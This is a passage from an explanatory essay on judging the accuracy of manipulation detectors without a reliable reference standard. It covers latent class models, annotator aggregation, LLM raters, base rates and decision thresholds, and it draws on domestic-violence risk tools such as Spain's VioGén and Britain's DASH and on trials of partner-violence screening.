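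The US Food and Drug Administration's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which regulates such tests, singled out this practice and its problems in guidance it drafted after a 1998 meeting. Some laboratories still use the practice. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a 2026 study of a test for respiratory viruses, retested disagreements and accepted the majority result out of three. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, from the same year, was more careful. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers didn't reclassify any result, because this agreement couldn't establish which test had been correct.

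Rutjes and colleagues apply several remedies to the same 324 specimens tested for chlamydia. The new test had a sensitivity of 87% against culture alone and 83% against a composite of culture and a DNA test. Retesting only the specimens on which the new test and culture disagreed raised the estimate to 92%. This is higher than the composite figure partly because the DNA test found two infections among the 294 specimens that were negative on both the new test and culture, which would not have been retested.

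### The latent class model

A latent class model estimates the accuracy of several measures without treating any of them as correct. It assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden classes, manipulative or not manipulative, and that each measure flags the two classes at different rates. The evaluator then looks for the prevalence of manipulative messages and the error rates of each measure that best explain how often each pattern of flags occurs.

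Call the prevalence *p*. Each measure flags a share *s* of the manipulative messages (its sensitivity) and a share *f* of the others (its false-alarm rate). If mistakes are unrelated within each class, the probability that all three flag a message is:

*p* × *s*(detector) × *s*(expert) × *s*(user) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(detector) × *f*(expert) × *f*(user)

With the example's figures, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.068, or the 68 messages in the table's first row. For a measure that clears the message, the evaluator replaces *s* with 1 − *s* and *f* with 1 − *f*. Each of the eight rows gives one such equation. In practice she knows only the counts and uses software to estimate the rates from them.

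This can work only if the data contain at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two measures produce four patterns of results, but the last count follows from the other three and the total, so they provide only three independent numbers.

| Measures | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two, in one population | 3 | 5 (one prevalence, two sensitivities, two specificities) |
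| Three, in one population | 7 | 7 (one prevalence, three sensitivities, three specificities) |
| Two, in two populations | 6 | 6 (two prevalences, two sensitivities, two specificities) |

With only a detector and an expert, many combinations of error rates fit the counts equally well. Adding the user's report gives the evaluator just enough information to estimate those rates.

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) shows how the three-measure model estimates each measure's accuracy from how often the measures agree. The calculation uses Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is the share of manipulative messages a measure flags minus the share of innocent ones it flags. In the example, the index is 0.70 for the detector, 0.65 for the expert and 0.40 for the user.

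The other ingredient is covariance, the share of messages that two measures both flag minus the share they would both flag if their flags had nothing to do with each other. For the detector and the expert, this is 0.116 − (0.24 × 0.18) = 0.0728. If their mistakes are unrelated, they flag the same messages more often than luck predicts only because both respond to manipulation. The covariance then equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 at a prevalence of 20%, times their two indices:

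- detector and expert: 0.16 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.0728
- detector and user: 0.16 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.0448
- expert and user: 0.16 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.0416

The evaluator multiplies the first two covariances and divides by the third. The expert's and the user's indices cancel, leaving 0.0784, which is 0.16 × 0.70². She divides by 0.16 and takes the square root to get the detector's index, 0.70, without knowing the truth about any message. The 0.16 depends on the prevalence, which she estimates from how often all three measures flag the same message.

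The equations have a mirror-image solution in which the classes are swapped and every measure does worse than guessing. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that the measures do better than guessing.

In 1988, Walter and Irwig applied a three-measure model to the findings of three radiologists who had checked X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for a thickened lung lining. Lim and colleagues repeated the analysis. If the first radiologist was right every time, the second found 52% of the cases. Under the model, the first found an estimated 75% and the second 63%. These estimates are reliable only if the radiologists missed cases independently of one another, but they may have missed the same ones because a faint shadow is hard for everyone to see.

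### Two measures in two populations

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two measures are enough if an evaluator applies both to two groups with different prevalence. Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. In Lim and colleagues' reanalysis, the estimated prevalence was 2.8% in the school district group and 71.6% in the sanatorium group.

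An evaluator could try this without relying on user reports, by having a detector and an expert assess messages from a refuge for abuse survivors and messages from couples in general. But the method assumes that each measure is equally accurate in both groups, and manipulation in the refuge messages is likely to be more blatant and easier to catch. Splitting one group by age or region might make the cases more alike, but if prevalence then hardly differs between the two parts, the second part adds almost no information.

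### Many annotators

Pattern banks often have a dozen or more annotators, each of whom labels only some of the messages. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a version of the latent class model for this situation in 1979. Their algorithm works in a loop:

1. Start with a guess about each message, such as the share of its annotators who flagged it.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate each annotator's error rates.
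3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each message is manipulative, giving more weight to annotators who make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two careless annotators each catch 60% of manipulative messages and wrongly flag 40% of the others, while a careful one catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. If the careless pair flag a message and the careful annotator clears it, a majority vote would label it manipulative. If 20% of all messages are manipulative, the algorithm gives only an 11% probability that this one is.

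Dawid and Skene's method estimates how reliable each annotator is from how well they agree with the rest. It is therefore good at finding annotators who click at random, but it has trouble when a majority shares a mistake. The family therapist who disagreed with the students about 17 of 100 messages would look unreliable and lose influence over the labels, even if she was right about all 17.

### When the measures share their mistakes

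Everything so far has depended on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose now that some innocent messages contain harsh words that mislead both the detector and the experts. Each makes as many mistakes as before, but 34 of the experts' 40 false alarms, rather than four, fall on messages that the detector also wrongly flags. The number of messages flagged by both rises from 116 to 146, which raises their covariance by 0.03 to 0.1028.

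If the evaluator repeats the calculation with prevalence fixed at 20%, she estimates the detector's index as 0.83, although it is still 0.70. Her estimate for the expert rises from 0.65 to 0.77, while her estimate for the user falls from 0.40 to 0.34, so the only measure with independent errors seems to have become less accurate. A full latent class model would estimate prevalence at about 26% and the detector's index at about 0.76. It would also fit the data almost perfectly, so the evaluator would have no warning that these estimates were wrong.

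Pepe and Janes say that the estimates "have no basis" when the assumption fails, and they caution against using the method in practice. The assumption probably fails often for manipulation. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons in medicine, and both apply here. Tests may respond to the same thing, as when a detector, an expert and a user all react to swearing. Severity may also affect every test, so that all of them catch the threats and miss a polite message like Ben's. A detector trained on expert labels also learns some of the experts' mistakes, and a user who has seen the detector's verdict may repeat it.

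The evaluator can add shared mistakes to the model, but each addition is another unknown to estimate, and with three measures the model already uses all seven available numbers. Adding measures helps because it supplies more numbers. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) used results from five tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on samples from 623 patients. Three of the tests worked similarly. A model that treated the tests' mistakes as unrelated predicted that 34 samples would be positive on all five tests, but 41 were. Allowing for shared mistakes among the three similar tests raised the prediction to 40.

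A good fit doesn't show that a model's accuracy estimates are right. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, cite studies in which models that made different assumptions about the tests' shared mistakes all fitted well but gave different accuracy estimates. It is safer to choose measures that are likely to fail in different ways. Lim and colleagues recommend tests that rely on different biology. For a detector that reads Ben's words, a useful second measure would be the judgment of someone who saw how he behaved but has never read the messages.

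### The class need not be manipulation

Latent class software sorts messages into two unlabeled groups, and the researcher supplies the label "manipulative". Construct validation is meant to address this problem of naming a hidden variable. Rutjes and colleagues report that it makes doctors uneasy about latent class results, because nobody has defined the disease in clinical terms.

Suppose the detector, the experts and the users all mostly react to hostility. The model would then divide the messages into hostile and polite ones. If the detector flagged 90% of the hostile messages, the evaluator would report a sensitivity of 90% for manipulation. The model would class Ben's message as innocent whatever he meant by it, and if a detector flagged it, the evaluator would count that as a false alarm.

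The model also assumes that all the measures concern the same condition, which Menten and Lesaffre (2015) stress in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. If the detector flags tactics, the experts judge intention and the users report a feeling, the hidden class will be whatever these have in common. An evaluator can see what that is by reading a sample of messages from each class.

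### Reporting a range

An evaluator seldom knows how many mistakes her measures share, so she can repeat the calculation under several assumptions. In the example with harsh words, the detector's index is 0.83 if she assumes no shared mistakes, 0.75 if shared mistakes account for 0.02 of the covariance, and 0.65 if they account for 0.04. A developer who publishes only the 0.83 has chosen the most favorable figure in that range.

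She can also calculate bounds that hold however the mistakes overlap. Suppose she knows the prevalence and the experts' error rates, and so knows that 40 of their flags are false. The detector and the experts both flagged 146 messages, so at least 106 of those must be manipulative. The detector therefore caught at least 106 of the 200 manipulative messages, or 53%. The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 100%. This range is wide, and she needed the experts' error rates to calculate it, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about shared mistakes.

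Rutjes and colleagues describe a study of a method for finding bladder cancer that reported a range like this. The researchers couldn't remove healthy-looking bladders to check for missed tumours, so they estimated a sensitivity of 78% under their most pessimistic assumptions and 97.5% under their most optimistic.

Evaluators can also use several standards side by side. De La Rosa, Valencia and colleagues (2008), in *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis*, planned to compare three blood tests with laboratory results, the judgment of a panel of three doctors and a latent class model. Tirlapur, Priest and colleagues (2013), in *Bladder pain syndrome*, faced a problem closer to Nora's, because doctors diagnose that condition from what patients report. They planned to assess two new tests against the judgment of a panel that wouldn't see the test results, with a latent class analysis as a further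 check. If a detector scores well against only one of several standards, that result is evidence about the standard as well as the detector.

### Judging AI raters without one correct label

Language models now do much of the labelling, so evaluators also need to check how accurately they label. The usual method is to collect several human ratings, reduce them to one label and count how often the model matches it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues object that more than one rating can be reasonable. Most readers might accept either "guilt-tripping" or "not guilt-tripping" for Ben's message. If the form makes them pick one and they lean towards "not guilt-tripping", a model that answers "guilt-tripping" is marked wrong, even though they would have accepted that answer.

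One proposed method is to ask people to tick every rating they consider reasonable, then compare the model's ratings with those sets. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual way of choosing a model could select one that performed as much as 31% worse than the model chosen by this method. For a manipulation detector, this would separate messages that nearly everyone calls manipulative from those where either rating is reasonable, and the evaluator could count an error only when the detector clearly contradicts the raters.

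Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) compare the model with individual human annotators instead of with a final label. Their *Alternative Annotator Test* leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the rest about as well as the omitted annotator did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. Passing would justify using the model in place of another student on a pattern bank. But if the students mistake sadness for guilt-tripping, a model that makes the same mistake will pass easily.

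A developer also can't get independent measures by asking five different language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them. A latent class analysis that treated five such models as independent could make all of them look far more accurate than they are.

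### What a study has to disclose

Readers cannot see any of these problems unless the researchers describe their standard. STARD is a checklist of what a study of diagnostic accuracy should report, including how the researchers chose participants, what standard they used and whether the people applying it knew the new test's result. *Development and validation of methods for assessing the quality of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004) presented QUADAS, a tool for people who review such studies. Reviewers use its later version, QUADAS-2, to judge the risk of bias in the choice of participants, the new test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study.

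QUADAS-2 and STARD both apply to manipulation detectors with little change. One QUADAS-2 question is whether the reference standard is likely to classify cases correctly, and for most studies of manipulation the answer would be "unclear". Under STARD, a study report should include a diagram of what happened to every participant, which would show how many disputed messages a developer had dropped before testing.

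Bertens and colleagues found that STARD had no specific items on expert panels, and that 83% of the studies they reviewed left out key information about their panels. The LEADING guideline addresses this with 20 reporting items, such as what the experts saw, whether they judged alone before talking, and how they settled disagreements. When Eijsbroek and colleagues checked 30 studies from 2022 and 2023, they found that a third of the items were missing on average. A developer who advertises that "experts confirmed" Nora's 82% should be able to provide the information required by all 20 items.

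## False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose an evaluator solves these problems and establishes that a detector flags 88% of manipulative cases and 10% of the others. GPT-4.1 reached these rates on planted manipulation when Srivastav and colleagues told it which kind to look for, so Nora's tool probably does worse. Even at these rates, the probability that her flag is right depends on the share of the tool's users who have been manipulated.

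### From error rates to a single result

Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have a manipulative partner. The detector flags 44 of the 50, but also 95 of the other 950, so only 44 of its 139 flags (32%) are right. If only ten of the 1,000 have a manipulative partner, then at the same error rates it flags about nine of them and 99 of the others, and only 8% of its flags are right.

Bayes' rule does the same sum for any prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*:

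probability that a flag is right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

probability that an all-clear is wrong = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

| Prevalence | Flags that are right | All-clears that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 69% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 12% |

A developer who makes flags more trustworthy by attracting users with more serious problems therefore makes the all-clears less trustworthy. (The 12% in the last row happens to match the share of manipulative cases that this detector misses, but it is a different quantity. It is the share of *reassured users* who shouldn't have been reassured.)

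The rule is easier to apply to one person using odds. A flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 88/10, or 8.8, and an all-clear multiplies them by 12/90, or about 0.13. If Nora thought the odds were even before she used the tool, a flag should raise them to 8.8 to 1, a probability of about 90%. Her tool gave her 82%, which, with these error rates, would be correct if about 34% of people in her position had a manipulative partner. If the 82% is meant as a probability, the tool's developer has in effect assumed a prevalence, and Nora should be able to find out what that prevalence is.

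When manipulation is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than sensitivity. Without a description of what to look for, o3 missed 52% of planted cases but wrongly flagged just 3% of innocent ones. At 5% prevalence, 46% of its flags would therefore be right, compared with 32% of GPT-4.1's. For 90% of flags to be right at that prevalence, a detector with 88% sensitivity could wrongly flag only about one innocent case in 200.

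### People who look for a detector

Nora opened the app because something had bothered her, and people who are bothered by a partner's messages are probably more likely to be manipulated than the general public. But some users are suspicious because they are anxious or have just read an article about gaslighting, and some are controlling partners looking for evidence against the person they control. Many manipulated people never suspect anything and so never look for a tool. Manipulation could be several times as common among users as among the public, and a survey of the public would not show this.

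A developer might try to estimate prevalence, *p*, from the share of users who get a flag. With the error rates above, that share is 0.88*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*), so if the tool flags 30% of users, *p* is 26%. But this works only if the error rates are right for these users, whose innocent cases are the ones that looked suspicious enough to check. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of those cases instead of 10%, *p* falls to 15%. The developer would also have to define what counts as manipulation, because more users will have received a guilt-tripping message than have a partner who intends to manipulate them.

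Prevalence also changes when the product does. If the developer adds the detector to a messaging app, where it scans everyone's chats automatically, prevalence might fall from 20% to 1%. Even if the error rates stayed the same, the share of flags that are correct would then fall from 69% to 8%.

### One false flag in fifty messages

Suppose a user pastes in a month of messages from a partner, 50 in all, and none of them are manipulative. The tool judges each message separately and wrongly flags 2% of innocent ones. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

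The tool's mistakes probably aren't independent, because people repeat themselves. If Ben innocently signs off with "I'll be fine on my own" every Friday, the tool may flag it every Friday. The average is still one false flag for every 50 innocent messages, but fewer innocent partners get flagged, and those who do get several flags. Nora could easily mistake several flags for a pattern of behaviour.

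Checking for more tactics also causes more false alarms. When Srivastav and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all ten of their tactic descriptions at once, it wrongly flagged 29% of innocent answers instead of 10%. Ten independent checks, each with a 10% error rate, would have wrongly flagged 65%, so the errors overlapped considerably.

The developer could require at least three flags before showing a warning. If the tool's mistakes are independent, this would cut the chance of a false warning over 50 messages from 64% to 8%. But the tool would then show no warning about a partner who sent only one or two cruel messages that month. Whichever rule the developer chooses, the evaluator should measure error rates for the verdicts users see, which may cover a month of messages rather than a single one.

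### Who pays for a wrong result

A false alarm might end a good relationship, which would hurt Ben as well as Nora. Ben never agreed to the test, doesn't know about it and has no chance to explain the message. In a workplace, a manager in his position could face a disciplinary hearing. False reassurance mostly harms the user, who may stop looking for an explanation or stop confiding in a friend. A controlling partner can also quote the result in the next argument.

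Children can suffer from either error. A false alarm raised in a custody dispute could reduce a child's time with a parent. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a case of false reassurance. A mother, Itziar P., asked a judge to stop her daughters' father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated that the risk was low, and seven months later the father killed both girls.

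A detector's average accuracy across all users is a poor measure of its effect on people whose suspicion is itself a symptom. A man with a persecutory delusion may be certain that his sister is turning the family against him. Chatbots have already confirmed beliefs like this for some users, and a detector could do the same even if it were fairly accurate. If he checks every message his relatives send, a 2% false-alarm rate will soon produce a flag. He may dismiss the hundreds of all-clears, or take them as a sign that his sister is being careful.

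### How likely is likely enough?

Whether Nora should act on a 32% chance depends on how bad each mistake would be. Call the harm of a miss *M* and the harm of a false alarm *F*. If the probability of manipulation is *p*, doing nothing costs *pM* on average, and acting costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Acting is better when *pM* is larger, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, Nora should act on a flag when the chance that it is right is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. She should therefore act at 5% prevalence, even though two out of three flags are wrong, but not at 1% prevalence, where only 8% are right.

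By the same reasoning, the tool is worth consulting only if its result could change a sensible decision. With the error rates above and a threshold of 20%, that requires a prevalence between about 3% and 65%. If prevalence is lower, a flag doesn't justify acting. If it is higher, the user should act whatever the result, because even an all-clear leaves the probability over 20%.

"Acting" can mean very different things, though. Ringing a helpline does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 5% chance that it is right might justify the call. Nora might reasonably want to be 80% sure before leaving Ben, because a mistake there would do much more harm, so a single cut-off in the software can't suit both decisions.

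At present the developer usually chooses the cut-off, and may never have thought of it as a judgement about harm. A company that worries about complaints from accused partners will prefer a high cut-off, while one that sells subscriptions to anxious people has a reason to prefer a low one. Nora has a better claim to decide, since most of the consequences are hers and she knows what she stands to lose. Her claim is weaker where the harm falls on someone else. She can decide how much risk to accept in her own relationship, but an employer shouldn't decide alone how many innocent managers it is willing to accuse. In the workplace, the people who could be accused ought to have a say in the ratio and a way to challenge a result.

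### What "low risk" has meant in Spain

The police have faced this choice for years with tools that estimate the risk of further domestic violence. Assaults often leave a record, so researchers can often find out what happened to people whom these tools wrongly reassured.

Police in Spain have used software called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk to women who report attacks. An officer answers 35 questions, such as whether the aggressor used a weapon, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can overrule the rating but accept it about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. Interior Ministry figures in the article show that 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated "low" reported further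 harm.

The investigation also looked at judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment. VioGén had rated the risk to 55 of them as negligible or low. One was Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband had punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family later won a case against the state for failing to assess the danger and protect her properly.

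The ratings can be informative despite the 55. 83% of the active cases in 2024 had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 56% of the women killed. If the 2024 proportions held throughout, a woman with a higher rating was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with one of the lowest two. Most of the deaths can still occur among people rated safe because there are so many more of them.

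The ministry replied that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also argued that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, which the arithmetic supports. About 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system had been killed. At that prevalence, if a detector had 88% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, one flag in 380 would be correct.

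The ministry's other defence is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. VioGén may have contributed to that fall, but much else could have changed since 2007, and outsiders have had little chance to check. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reported in 2025 that nobody had audited the algorithm independently. Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that an outside audit might endanger the women on file. He also dismissed a critical study by the organisation Eticas because it had not used VioGén's data. Eticas had offered a confidential audit in 2018, but the ministry hadn't approved it.

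Even a perfect audit would face the difficulty that the rating changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. A high rating brings police protection, and if that protection works, some women with high ratings are never attacked again and look like false alarms. A low rating brings less protection, which can make an attack more likely. Lina, the woman in the BBC's report, had a "medium" rating, which meant that the police would contact her again within 30 days, rather than within a week as for a "high" rating. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and the police arrested her former partner.

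A new version of VioGén with four risk levels replaced the old five-level system in mid-2025, but the tool is still disputed. In March 2026, the regional government of Madrid asked for a review of the questionnaires. It reported that three of the last four women killed in the region, allegedly by partners or former partners, had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the government repeated the request in October, on the grounds that only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating. The low share could reflect a sensible threshold or a shortage of officers, so it isn't a fault in itself. But it does show that a higher threshold for protection puts more people in the group that gets the least help.

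In *La fiscala de Violencia sobre la Mujer rechaza que existan fallos*, Peralta (2026) reports that Spain's lead prosecutor on violence against women, María Eugenia Prendes, has denied that the system has failures but recommended a fresh risk assessment before a court lets a protection order lapse. In November, Spain's transparency council gave the Interior Ministry ten days to disclose VioGén's technical faults, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*. On 1 December, the acting interior minister announced another revision of the police assessment, with indicators for digital harassment and economic control. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, puts the number of active cases at 106,992.

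### A British checklist that barely separates the groups

British police forces have used a checklist called DASH since 2009. An officer asks the victim 27 questions, then grades the risk as standard, medium or high. Fourteen "yes" answers usually mean high, but the officer can choose a different grade. *Dashing Hopes* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) compared the grades with what happened over the following year in 41,570 cases between partners or former partners. In 5.6% of them, the police recorded a charge for serious violence or a sexual offence against the same victim.

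Officers had graded only 5.7% of the victims who suffered serious harm as high risk, and 67.2% as standard. These figures imply that about 5% of all victims graded standard suffered serious harm, compared with about 9% of those graded high. A victim who was told her risk was standard therefore learned almost nothing, since this lowered her estimated chance of serious harm only from 5.6% to about 5%.

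The grades ranked a victim who was later harmed above one who wasn't only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some victims graded high may have escaped harm because they got extra help, but only 3.7% of cases had that grade, so this can't explain much of the result. The data also leave out unreported harm.

Officers' grades were right in 91.4% of cases, counting "medium" as a failure to predict serious harm, but grading every case as "standard" would have been right in 94.4%. That policy would still be absurd, because it would treat a missed assault as no worse than an unnecessary visit. The threshold formula is more useful. Assuming that extra help prevents the harm, giving it to the "high" group is worthwhile only if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 19 times as bad, everyone in the "standard" group should get the help too. The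 grade therefore affects who should get help only if the decision-maker considers a miss between ten and about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

DASH performed better in a later study. Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, used records from Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales, which had retrained its officers and added a second check on every grade. They compared 62 offenders who went on to commit potentially deadly violence with 432 who had only one recorded incident. The grades ranked offenders in the first group above those in the second 67% of the time. Better training may explain some of the improvement. The comparison was also easier because it left out everyone between the two extremes.

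Even so, only 16 of the 62 had a high grade before the deadly offence. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but Caulfield and colleagues warn that it would spread the police more thinly and might leave the most dangerous offenders with less supervision.

Their figures also show how much a study's design can exaggerate a flag's accuracy. Of the 39 people in these two groups with a high grade, 16 (41%) went on to commit deadly violence. But the 432 one-time offenders were a sample from 9,201. If 5.3% of all 9,201 had a high grade, as in the sample, that would be about 490 people, and only 3% of everyone with a high grade would have gone on to commit deadly violence.

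In 2022, the College of Policing introduced a replacement for the DASH questionnaire that is meant to be better at identifying coercive control. More than half of police forces still use DASH, according to a BBC request for information cited in Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks*.

VioGén and DASH also depend on what people tell the police. A Spanish woman called Luz told the New York Times that she was repeatedly rated low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to give a full account. After a lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme. Nora's tool could miss manipulation in the same way if she leaves out the evenings she is embarrassed about.

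### Second tests, refusals and ranges

Medical screening has dealt with both errors for decades. Most women who are called back after a mammogram do not have breast cancer. The wait can be frightening, but further scans or a biopsy usually settle the question. Screening programmes also tell people to see a doctor about a new lump even if their last result was clear, because the test can miss a cancer and another can grow before the next appointment. Developers of manipulation detectors can likewise tell users that a clear result is no reason to ignore what they notice later. But manipulation detection has no equivalent of a biopsy, so a false flag for guilt-tripping may never be corrected.

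One remedy is to let the tool give no verdict when it is uncertain. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users have a manipulative partner. The detector described above gives 176 correct flags, 80 false alarms, 720 correct all-clears and 24 wrong all-clears. If it gives no verdict in the 200 least certain cases, and these consist of 36 correct flags, 50 false alarms, 98 correct all-clears and 16 wrong all-clears, the share of flags that are correct rises from 69% to 82%. The share of all-clears that are wrong falls from 3% to about 1%.

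The drawback is that 52 of the 200 people with a manipulative partner get no answer, and some of them may take "unable to tell" to mean that nothing is wrong. A developer could also reach almost any accuracy by having the tool refuse every hard case, so the share of refusals belongs next to the accuracy figure. Still, refusing is often better than answering anyway. In 19% of the incidents left after Turner and colleagues cleaned their data, the answer to all 27 DASH questions was "not known", yet each of those victims had a risk grade.

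Another remedy is to give a range. If prevalence among users could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, an honest report would put the chance that a flag is correct between 32% and 90%. Nora may find that useless, or pay attention only to the end that matches her fears. The developer could narrow the range by asking how suspicious she was beforehand and using her answer as the starting odds. This is sound if her suspicion is well founded. But a man who is 99% sure that his sister is plotting against him would get a result of 99.9%, almost entirely because of his own certainty.

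### Two ways to say that nothing turned up

The message "no listed tactic found in this text" is easier for a developer to defend than "you are not being manipulated," but it is still wrong if the detector missed a listed tactic.

Spain's Interior Ministry made a similar correction. VioGén's lowest risk level used to be called "No Apreciado", meaning that the assessment had found no appreciable risk. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) abolished it, partly because the name seemed to contradict the assaults, some of them serious, that followed in some cases. The old level represented the risk in the general population. The new lowest level, "low", represents the risk of an average woman within a population of victims, which is a less misleading comparison for someone who has just reported an attack.

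Better wording may not change how people use a result. DASH carefully defines "standard" as no evidence *indicating* that serious harm is likely, but a busy officer acts on the grade, not the definition. After Lobna Hemid's husband beat her in 2022, VioGén rated her risk as low. When her brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment.

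Users of a detector might likewise shorten "no listed tactic found in this text" to "it's fine". An evaluator can test this by showing people the same messages with one of the two wordings, chosen at random, and asking how likely they think it is that the sender manipulates his partner. If the average answer is 15% with either wording, the careful one protects the developer from complaints but doesn't help Nora. If it is 15% with "it's fine" and 30% with the careful wording, people read them differently. The evaluator would then want to know whether 30% is too high, since a wording that reassures nobody could leave people with harmless partners as worried as before.

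Asking participants what the tool had checked would help explain the result. Someone who answers "whether he manipulates her" has missed the qualification. The developer could then try putting the limits first, for example: "This tool read 50 messages. It can't assess what happens in person. It found none of the 11 tactics on its list."

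## Trials of whether using the tool helps people

Nora could get a correct result, understand what it covers and still be no better off. She may already have known that Ben guilt-trips her, or she may confront him and make things worse. In medicine, a test is accurate if its results are usually right, and useful if people who take it end up better off than they would have been without it. An accurate test for a disease that nobody can treat may only give people more time to worry. In Scienceline's *Screening for Domestic Violence May Not Help*, Harriet MacMillan, who led a large trial of screening for partner violence, argues against screening for anything "unless you have an effective intervention" to offer the people it identifies.

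### Letting chance decide who gets the test

To find out whether a test is useful, researchers randomly assign people to be tested or not, then follow both groups. Following only the people who chose to take it would be misleading, because people often look for help when things are at their worst and many would have improved anyway.

*A nurse-delivered, clinic-based intervention to address intimate partner violence among low-income women* describes a trial in Mexico City. Nurses in some clinics gave abused women a counselling session and a second one three months later, while women in other clinics got only screening and a referral card. After 15 months, the odds of violence had fallen by 60% among the counselled women and by 49% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the comparison group, the counselling would have looked very successful.

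A trial like this can show whether the tool helps people without establishing who was manipulated or which messages were manipulative. Suppose 1,000 people in Nora's position sign up and a random half get the tool. Six months later, the evaluator asks everyone how afraid they are at home. If the people with the tool are clearly less afraid, the tool helped them on average.

The trial needs an outcome that is good or bad no matter who it happens to. Break-ups are a poor choice. If the tool caused 50 extra break-ups, the trial would give the same total whether 40 of those people had left a manipulative partner and ten a harmless one, or the other way round.

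A successful trial would not prove that the tool is accurate. Users might feel better because they wrote everything down, or because the app gave them a helpline number. An average improvement could also hide harm from false flags to a minority of users. After such a trial, the developer could truthfully advertise that users were less afraid six months later, but not that the tool detects manipulation.

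### What screening for partner violence achieved

Researchers have run trials of whether short questionnaires about partner violence help the women screened. Clinics give these questionnaires to women whether or not anyone suspects abuse. Some are fairly accurate. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse* (2025) cites nine studies of tools for detecting violence in the past year, with sensitivities from 26% to 87% and specificities from 80% to 97%. Most studies of such tools used a longer questionnaire as the reference standard.

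MacMillan's trial, *Screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (2009), involved 6,743 women at 26 emergency departments and clinics in Ontario. About half filled in a questionnaire before their appointment, and their clinicians were told of any positive result. The rest filled it in afterwards, so the researchers could identify abused women in both groups, but only the first group's clinicians knew the results during the appointment.

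Screening made women more likely to discuss violence with their clinician. I.M. Matters (2012) reports that 44% of the screened group did so, compared with 8% of the unscreened group. The evidence that screening made them safer is much weaker. Among women who had reported violence, 46% of the screened group and 53% of the unscreened group experienced it again within 18 months. These results are compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of further violence to a doubling. Quality of life improved slightly more in the screened group, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the women they had lost touch with, more than 40% of each group.

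*Effect of Screening for Partner Violence on Women's Quality of Life* (2012) had much better follow-up, reaching 87% of 2,708 women in Cook County, Illinois, after a year. One group answered screening questions on a computer and got a list of local services if they screened positive. Another group got the list without screening, and a third got neither. The groups did not differ in quality of life, further violence or the share who had contacted a service. Fierce Healthcare's *Screening for partner violence doesn't improve outcomes* reports that the groups' use of healthcare was still similar after three years.

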